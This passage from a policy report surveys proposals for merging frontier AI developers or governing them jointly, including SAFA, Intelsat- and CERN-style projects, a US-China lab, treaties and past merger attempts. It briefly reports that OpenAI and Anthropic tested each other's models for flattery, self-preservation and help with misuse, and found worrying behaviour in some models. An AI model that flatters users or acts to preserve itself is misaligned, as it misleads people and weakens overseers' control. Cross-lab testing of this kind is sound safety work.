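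The companies would also need a rule for shutting the system down. Critch and Krueger mention two possibilities: requiring everyone's consent, or letting any single party order a shutdown. Suppose each of two partners would independently recognise a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of months. If either can stop the system, the partners catch 96% of real dangers but have a needless shutdown in almost 10% of months. If both must agree, needless shutdowns almost disappear, but the partners catch only 64% of real dangers. Critch and Krueger point out that frequent shutdowns could make the system too unreliable to be worth sharing, and a partner could use the threat of one as blackmail. They suggest giving shutdown powers only to trustworthy, secure institutions, and making those powers revocable.

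### What the companies were planning in late 2026

The companies' own plans were much more modest. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would set rules for AI developers but not develop AI itself. The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body. He based his proposal on FINRA, an organisation that American brokerage firms fund and that oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

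The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would copy FINRA but without the federal supervision. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted government oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were planning such an organisation, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. In early December, there was no public sign of a launch.

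The fullest account of the plan is 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre, or who could join. They did not expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open-source models at first. Some people in the industry worried that the standards would keep competitors out.

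The planners also had not said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. SAFA could improve the chance of catching such a company, but without a penalty it would have to rely on embarrassment to deter violations.

The companies will probably have to choose their auditors before SAFA can certify them. In September, six companies, including the three behind SAFA, signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

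OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, looking for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This is only one trial, but Anthropic evidently did not use it just to criticize a competitor.

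OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a more formal arrangement for stress-testing each other's AI. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September 2026. The two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for reasons that are not public.

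Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles. The first is that a tester might learn trade secrets or use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The second is that a company that released a model after a rival's written warning could face enormous legal liability if something went wrong. The second seems the better explanation, since the deal covered only models that were already on sale. But the companies do guard their secrets closely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish. Companies that worry about an evaluator's report would find it much harder to share their research with a competitor in a joint company. A full merger would partly avoid that problem, because the partners would no longer have secrets to keep from each other, but they would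 have to reveal a lot to each other before agreeing on a price.

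## Which joint projects would governments lead?

Unlike companies, governments can support a joint project by ordering outsiders to stop, deciding who may buy the best chips, paying for training runs that private investors would not fund, and lifting competition rules that would block it. The main proposals differ on which countries would belong and what would happen to existing developers.

| Proposal | Members | Who pays | Who decides | Existing developers |
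|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelsat for AGI** | The US and eight allies, then others | Members and outside investors | Members, with votes tied to investment and 52% for the US | Work as contractors |
| **Allied partnership** | The US, its allies and large companies | Governments and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | Join, or wait for the newest chips |
| **US-China laboratory** | The US and China | Both governments | Not specified | One from each country merges |
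| **Global project after a treaty** | Presumably the treaty's signatories | Not specified | Not specified | Stay under the treaty's limits |
| **Open Global Investment** | Shareholders anywhere | Private and state investors | Company boards, under the host government's rules | Carry on, or sell to a single champion |

### How Intelsat worked

The most detailed proposal copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in this technology and could have built a network alone. The telephone company AT&T was planning one, but its satellites needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted to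 reach poor countries too, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to set up a global system with other countries.

Two years later the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. Members put in capital, earned a return on it and had free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the satellites. Votes depended on how much each country would use the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. MacAskill and Hadshar put the initial American share of the votes at 60.1%. It would fall as more countries joined, but a cap on the newcomers' votes kept it from dropping below 50.5%.

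The US could therefore block any decision, but fourteen important ones required its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US also needed some European support. On certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5% requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days, and the US could then go ahead without Europe. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

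The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the US promised to renegotiate them. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. Talks began in 1969, the year the network reached every continent, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's management after a transition and gave countries a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. By 2001 rich countries no longer supported it as a public body, and it became a private company.

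Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology when it wants something from its allies. The US needs more from its allies today than it did then, since it cannot yet replace the chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands or TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan. But Intelsat is much weaker evidence that governments can end a race between companies. Satellite communication was barely a business in 1964, and AT&T could not launch satellites without the US government, which controlled the rockets. AI developers, by contrast, already have their own chips, products and customers.

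The promise to renegotiate may not work for an AGI project either. The US gave up votes in 1973 as its lead was shrinking. If AGI made the American lead grow, the US would have less reason to honour such a promise, and its allies would have less to bargain with.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill based a plan on this history, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the US, four countries that already share intelligence with it (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

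The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders would share 15%, with each founder investing in proportion to its stake. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train very large models without permission nor attack members. New members and private investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies that bought shares would receive profits but no votes.

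With 52% of the votes, the US could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes. In MacAskill's summary, they would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the US would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits this requirement. Until somebody buys the 23%, the US would hold 52 of the 77 shares in existence, or 67.5%, so under the draft it could take every major decision by itself. The same would be true if companies bought the whole 23%, since their shares carry no votes.

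Giving the US so much control is partly deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions. The US could then run the project day to day, which should make the project quicker and more acceptable to Washington.

The project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own whatever they built. A developer could no longer capture the market for AGI by finishing first, but it would still want the contract. Whether that made it careful or hasty would depend on what the governments rewarded. If they hired two companies and gave the next contract to whichever produced the stronger model, the companies would race each other within the project.

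In MacAskill's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty, however, lets others train models with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations if the project approves and can check that they are not teaching the model to automate AI research. Another note in Forethought's series argues for limiting only the most dangerous abilities, because that would reduce the incentive to race and help win over the industry, but says this may not be technically feasible. Companies already sell models that write software, and a model that does this very well is probably also useful for AI research.

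The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but in return the project would have a large enough lead to slow down or stop for a few months at critical points. As with a merger that pools chips, this is worthwhile only if the project actually does so. A divided board might struggle to agree on a pause, and an American majority worried about China might not want one.

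MacAskill is tentative about all this. His main worries are bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this work.

### How Britain lost access to the atomic project

Allies who joined an American-led project would be trusting the US to keep sharing once it had what it wanted. The US did not keep sharing its atomic bomb work with Britain after the Second World War, although Britain had contributed to it. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was practical, and their report helped persuade the Americans to build one. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt combined the two countries' efforts and promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Leading British scientists then moved to the American project. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue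 full collaboration after the war.

Roosevelt died the following April. Most members of Congress knew nothing of these promises, and in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with any other country. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the British and Canadian role as mainly handing over research and scientists to an American project.

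Britain had given its best ideas early and kept nothing that the Americans still needed. An ally in an AI project could end up in the same position after paying for the data centres and sending its researchers. It might also have less time to recover. Britain managed for six years without a bomb of its own, but a country shut out of an AI project might never catch up if the project was improving its own AI.

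Today's allies have leverage because they could disrupt the steady supply of new chips that AI developers need. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that this leverage could vanish once the US owned enough chips to develop AGI. MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's computing power outside the US and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, it would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that two thirds must agree to unlock them. These measures would have given Britain much more bargaining power in 1946. But they would not stop the US from hiring the same contractors to train a new model in American data centres, although starting again would take time and money.

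The US had its own reasons to be wary of partners. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the atomic project, was a British citizen. An AI project would carry a similar risk, and a spy could steal a finished model as well as the knowledge of how to make one.

The wartime project had an easier task in another respect, because its only customer was the military and no company expected large profits from selling the bomb. The governments did not have to buy out competing businesses or persuade their shareholders.

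### CERN and the allied partnership

People often call a government-led project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators, which had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Belfield sees the same pressure in AI, where the largest training runs already cost more than any university can afford. CERN's members could also commit gradually, deciding on one machine at a time.

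CERN did not have to reconcile commercial rivals because no company made money from discovering particles. Physicists elsewhere competed with it for discoveries, but it publishes its results. It also does no military work, so countries hostile to one another could take part. In a joint AI project, developers would give up income and secrets, and governments would worry about what a rival could do with the results. Such a project could still use CERN's method of sharing large costs step by step, but that method does not settle who would give up what.

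Belfield therefore prefers the F-35 fighter aircraft programme as a model. The US leads the programme, allies pay part of the cost, and those that contribute more get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. The main contractor is a private company, Lockheed Martin. However, the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The AI version would bring together the US, allies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments and companies would share the cost. Belfield rejects outright nationalisation, partly because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars. The partnership would absorb them in stages:

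1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other buyers have already ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model, with thorough testing before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members repeat it on a larger scale with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
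4. Chip makers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, for a fixed period. Private developers can join, train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models. Once the partnership has finished training on the chips, it can sell them to licensed companies.
5. The partnership offers rivals such as China inspections and information about its training runs, to reassure them that it is not planning an attack.

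Stage four needs no law against private frontier training, because a developer that refused to join would fall behind by a generation of chips. But a large number of older chips can often do the work of a smaller number of new ones, and the leading developers have bought enormous numbers of chips since Belfield wrote. Chip makers would also have to turn away some of their best customers. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less useful if better algorithms made computing power less important.

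Until stage four, the partnership might increase the number of frontier developers. Belfield wants the pilot to work with existing companies rather than compete with them, but those companies would still train their own systems. In the race models, an extra well-funded competitor usually makes everyone less careful, so the years of transition could be more dangerous than leaving the companies alone.

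Allies would have no votes in this plan. Belfield expects the US government to consult them and then decide. The partnership's clusters would be in the US, protected by American security agencies. Allies could always withdraw, but after Britain's experience that looks like weak protection, because a threat to leave loses force once an ally has paid and is weakest once the model exists.

Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely American one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and the safety ranking depends on the partnership having a clear lead and choosing to use it for testing.

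### A laboratory shared by the US and China

Belfield's partnership would leave China as the main outsider. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) instead propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. Their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

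Goldstein and Salib think AI disarmament is hopeless. A country that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, they argue, but a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines, inventions and wealth it might bring. Sharing AI would cost almost nothing, because a model is software and the leading country can copy it for the other. But the two countries might not trust each other, since either could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. If they jointly owned the world's best laboratory, each would know that it had the best model available.

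The proposal's weak point is keeping the joint laboratory in first place. Either country could pass everything it learned there to a secret national project, which would start level with the joint laboratory and need only a small improvement to get ahead. Such leaks would defeat the joint laboratory's purpose, although Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the two countries as an advantage. The joint laboratory could stay ahead if it had most of the world's AI chips. That would require the American developers outside it to accept being second best, and the proposal includes no ban to force them to do so.

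A country that is ahead also has more to lose from equal shares. Belfield considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of AI's military value and the risk of theft. President Trump rejected the idea on September 26, 2026, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Goldstein and Salib would reply that a large lead is itself dangerous, because a country about to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack first. That argument will persuade an American president only if he believes China might attack.

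The summit did produce a smaller agreement between the two leaders to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

### A global project as the way out of a treaty

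Governments could also limit AI development first and combine it later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty between China and NATO members that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. One possible condition for raising the cap, which Finke takes from a treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025), is that the world has set up a single, internationally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. The project could then exceed the cap while everyone else stayed under it.

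This order avoids the dangerous transition in Belfield's plan. Companies would not be racing while governments negotiated votes and funding, and the project would have no unrestricted competitors in the signatory countries when it opened. But the US and China would have to agree on a cap before anything else, and they would need to detect cheating. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so a fairly small violation could change which country leads.

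Finke's assessment of the condition is mixed. It is easy to verify, because everyone can see whether the project exists. It is only a moderate guide to safety, because a global project would still have to work out which systems were safe to build. It also has little precedent and would require countries to give up a lot of sovereignty. Countries might never create the project, because it might become more powerful than any of them, and the cap would then stay in place indefinitely. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in force by refusing, which it might do if it was behind and wanted time to catch up.

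Finke instead recommends that the treaty run for five years while a new international body works out safety conditions for raising the cap. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A global project might still emerge during that time, but permission to resume would not depend on it.

### Keeping the companies and widening their ownership

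In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI development to private companies and letting investors around the world buy shares in them. The host government, probably the US, would regulate the companies and commit to not seizing them. Bostrom describes one version with several companies and another with one, and does not choose between them.

The single-company version amounts to a merger with government help. The US could subsidise one developer, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive competition law so that the developer could buy them. Foreign countries could own shares, perhaps up to 20% each. To discourage the US from seizing the company, it could keep some data centres abroad and give several foreign governments keys that would halt the American data centres if enough of those governments agreed. Influential Americans would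 own shares too, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure, whereas Britain had no such allies in Congress when the US ended nuclear cooperation with it in 1946.

Bostrom acknowledges that if there are several companies, they will still race each other. Wider ownership mainly affects the rivalry between countries. A Chinese stake in the American developers would work like cross-shareholding between companies, but a small stake has only a small effect. Bostrom thinks it might make other countries' projects somewhat less urgent but is nowhere near enough at present to make them stop.

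Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Share ownership around the world scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An American national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because it would exclude almost 96% of humanity. This comparison is more relevant to profits than to control, because some shares can carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on their class. If the founders kept 1% of the shares in the top class and the public held the rest in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom also wants votes to be spread widely, but selling shares to the world does not guarantee this.

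The model's greatest advantage is that much of it already exists. It relies on ordinary company law and private money, so governments would not need to spend years negotiating a treaty. Bostrom also points out that a "CERN for AGI" or an "Intelsat for AGI" would not stop others from building AGI unless countries also banned other projects. Countries willing to accept a ban for the sake of an international organisation might accept one for the sake of a company they partly owned, though he admits they might not. China seems unlikely to close its own laboratories in favour of an American corporation, even if it could buy a large number of shares.

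### What governments have started to build

Most governments have shown more interest in inspecting frontier developers than in combining them. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Inspection might make a merger less necessary if rivals could see the results.

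Europe has gone further and started a joint laboratory, EFAI, which the French presidency announced on December 2 in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries back the non-profit, which will receive computing time from public machines and €800 million from private partners over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion in total and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

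The European laboratory pools money and computers across borders, as CERN did, but it aims to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI. If it succeeds, it will add one more frontier developer. The laboratory is small for that task. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a computing cluster for the GPT-6 generation of models would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

It could still affect whether a larger joint project happens. Belfield and MacAskill both suggest that American allies could get better terms in a US-led project if they had a credible alternative. A laboratory with €1 billion is not yet one, and Europe probably gets more bargaining power for now from its control over chip-making machines.

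## What has happened when AI developers tried to combine?

No deal has yet joined two of the companies that lead AI development today. Most attempts to combine developers have had aims other than reducing competition, such as raising money or catching up with a competitor. Several broke down over who would be in control, and some of the people who lost those disputes founded new developers.

| Combination | What happened | Effect on the race |
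|---|---|---|
| **Google and DeepMind, 2014** | Google bought DeepMind and later refused it more autonomy | One independent developer fewer, until OpenAI opened in response |
| **OpenAI and Tesla, 2018** | OpenAI's other founders refused | Musk left and later founded a competitor |
| **OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023** | Talks ended within days | None |
| **Musk's bid for OpenAI, 2025** | OpenAI's board refused | None |
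| **xAI and SpaceX, 2026** | Completed | The same number of developers, one of them richer |
| **Cohere and Aleph Alpha, 2026** | Agreed in September, subject to regulators' approval | Two small developers would become a larger one |

### DeepMind's sale to Google

DeepMind was a London start-up that aimed to build AGI. Facebook had wanted to buy it, but Google did so in January 2014, for a price that news reports put at between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind's founders, who included Demis Hassabis, got Google to agree that nobody would use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it. Google never named the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once.

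After selling to Google, DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more independence. They suggested, among other things, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement. Google was paying for the laboratory, which lost almost £500 million in 2019, and had little reason to give up control. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could have gone to another buyer, whereas afterwards they could at most threaten to leave.

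Google already had its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, so the purchase put two of the strongest research groups of the time under one owner. They stayed separate for nine years and were sometimes rivals. Google merged them in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to move faster. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would significantly speed up Google's progress. This is the closest thing so far to a completed merger of two leading laboratories.

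The 2014 purchase did not reduce the number of independent developers for long either. Sam Altman persuaded Elon Musk to fund OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the one to build powerful AI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI opened in December 2015. A merger can alarm outsiders so much that they start a new team, and race models with a fixed number of teams cannot capture this effect.

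### Musk's proposals for OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By the middle of 2017 its founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers, far more than donors were likely to give. They discussed setting up a company that could take investors' money. Musk, the largest donor, wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. He told the others that his control would soon shrink as the board grew.

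Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, did not trust that assurance. In an email that September, they reminded Musk that he had helped start OpenAI because he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They thought it made no sense to respond with a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and the talks collapsed.

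Early in 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, Musk's car company, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish its self-driving software, Tesla would sell more cars, and the profits would pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk endorsed the idea and forwarded it to OpenAI's other leaders. He called it the only path with any hope of rivalling Google, though he thought even this had a small chance. The other leaders refused, and Musk left the board that February.

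These proposals were attempts to build a stronger competitor to Google. Tesla was not a frontier developer, so a merger would not have reduced the number of frontier developers. But the dispute is good evidence about the obstacles to any merger. The founders had worked together for two years and all agreed that OpenAI needed more money, but they could not reach a deal because each side feared what the other might do with AGI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger does more good when enmity between the teams is high, but people who care very much about who builds AGI are also the least likely to hand control of their own project to someone else.

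Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year, accusing its leaders of betraying the nonprofit. Much of what is known about these negotiations comes from emails the two sides released during the dispute. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that on May 18, 2026, after 11 days of testimony and arguments, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

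The jurors ruled only on the time limit, so they never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had done anything wrong. Musk has announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the company needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, much the same reason Musk had given for OpenAI to join Tesla. They also called the suit a tactic to slow down a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, but Musk denied this.

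In February 2025, Musk led a group of investors, including xAI, that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest in OpenAI. A purchase might have led to a merger between OpenAI and xAI, which would have left one fewer frontier developer. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer within days, and its chair, Bret Taylor, called it an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition. After years of hostility between Musk and OpenAI, the directors would probably have distrusted any offer from him, whatever its effect on safety.

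### A merger offer over a weekend

The closest two leading developers have come to merging was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about combining the two companies. The Information reported at the time that the board made the approach as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job.

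Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, gave more detail in sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have merged with OpenAI and taken over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had made first contact. He was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that the other directors, particularly Helen Toner, were much more supportive. The directors discussed it on a call with Anthropic's leaders, who raised practical obstacles, and the proposal went no further.

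Sutskever did not say what the obstacles were, but some are easy to guess. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had just agreed to put billions into Anthropic. All three investors would have wanted a say in how to divide the merged company, and OpenAI's board was trying to replace its chief executive within days. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees also threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. If they had left, Anthropic would have acquired OpenAI's name and models without most of the people who built them, and Microsoft would have become a frontier developer, so the merger would not have reduced the number of competitors.

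Altman returned within five days. The episode is weak evidence about whether a merger could work, because neither company had prepared for one and the board's immediate problem was finding a leader. But it suggests that a board cannot merge a frontier developer against its staff's wishes, even with the legal power to do so.

### Deals that built stronger competitors

Deals completed in the past few years have mostly increased competition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had been training large models, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection stopped trying to build the most capable models, but its former staff trained new models at Microsoft, which had until then relied mostly on OpenAI's.

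SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, exchanging each xAI share for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk wanted to put data centres in orbit. The deal also gave xAI, which was losing a lot of money, a much richer parent.

The merger did not reduce racing between AI developers. SpaceX had not been training frontier models, and Musk already controlled both companies, so they were not rivals. The merged company then used its shares to expand further, closing a $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, on August 14, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026).

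Cursor had been selling its users access to OpenAI's models. Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the supply contract under a change-of-ownership clause, and proposed to stop on November 12. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. It had been buying computing power from SpaceX for five months, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A merger can therefore end cooperation with outsiders, who may no longer want to supply a company once a competitor owns it.

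Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, announced in April 2026 that it would combine with Aleph Alpha of Germany. The companies signed the agreement on September 16. They call it a merger, but a source familiar with the deal described Cohere as the buyer (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The combined company will keep Cohere's name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Its chief operating officer and chief research officer will come from Aleph Alpha. In September the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year.

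The company formed by merging Cohere and Aleph Alpha will reportedly be worth about $20 billion, while investors valued Cohere alone at $7 billion a year earlier (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Much of the difference seems to reflect new money and hopes of growth. Schwarz Group, a German retailer that already owns shares in Aleph Alpha, plans to invest €500 million, and a group of investors backed by the Canadian government could add $3 billion.

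Cohere (2026) also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Such safeguards protect Canadian and German customers who do not want an American or Chinese supplier, but they are not a promise to develop AI more slowly or test it more thoroughly. When asked whether the company could truly rival OpenAI and Anthropic, Samuel Weinbach, the incoming chief research officer, said yes and that this was why they were joining forces.

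If Weinbach is right, the merger will increase the number of frontier developers, since neither company is one today. But the merged company still seems a long way from becoming one. Cohere's revenue was $240 million in 2025, and the merged company's reported value is about a tenth of the value of the shares that OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds in OpenAI.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

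The one prominent commitment to combine for the sake of safety came from OpenAI, which published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. OpenAI explained there that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project met certain conditions, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The conditions are:

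1. The project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".
2. It comes close to building AGI, meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
3. It does so before OpenAI does.

OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter does not specify who decides whether a project qualifies, so presumably OpenAI does.

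Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI, had pushed for the clause, according to Tech Brew's description of his notes from the time. When OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping the clause at the top. Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the contract would let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. In the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei recalls thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". He says Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this.

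Even with Microsoft's veto, OpenAI could have kept part of its promise by no longer training new models or by lending its researchers to another project. But the veto would have ruled out a merger, the fullest kind of help, and Microsoft would probably have objected to the rest too, since it had paid for a share of OpenAI's future profits.

Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic. The quarrel over the clause was only one of their reasons, but it means a promise designed to end a race helped create one of OpenAI's main competitors. When OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman told his staff to hurry out a competing product, and they released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which cites four people familiar with the matter.

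### Whether the trigger has been met

The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped competing rests largely on Altman's own forecasts. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz comment that this was arguably the point at which the Charter allowed for OpenAI to stop competing and cooperate. In 2026 Altman went further and said he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. If AGI is that close for OpenAI, a competitor at a similar level probably has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since people who left OpenAI over safety founded it.

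One reply is that Altman's forecasts are about OpenAI. OpenAI promised to help another project only if that project gets close to AGI first, and a company that expects to build AGI within months can reasonably believe it is ahead. On this reading, OpenAI would not think the promise applies to it now.

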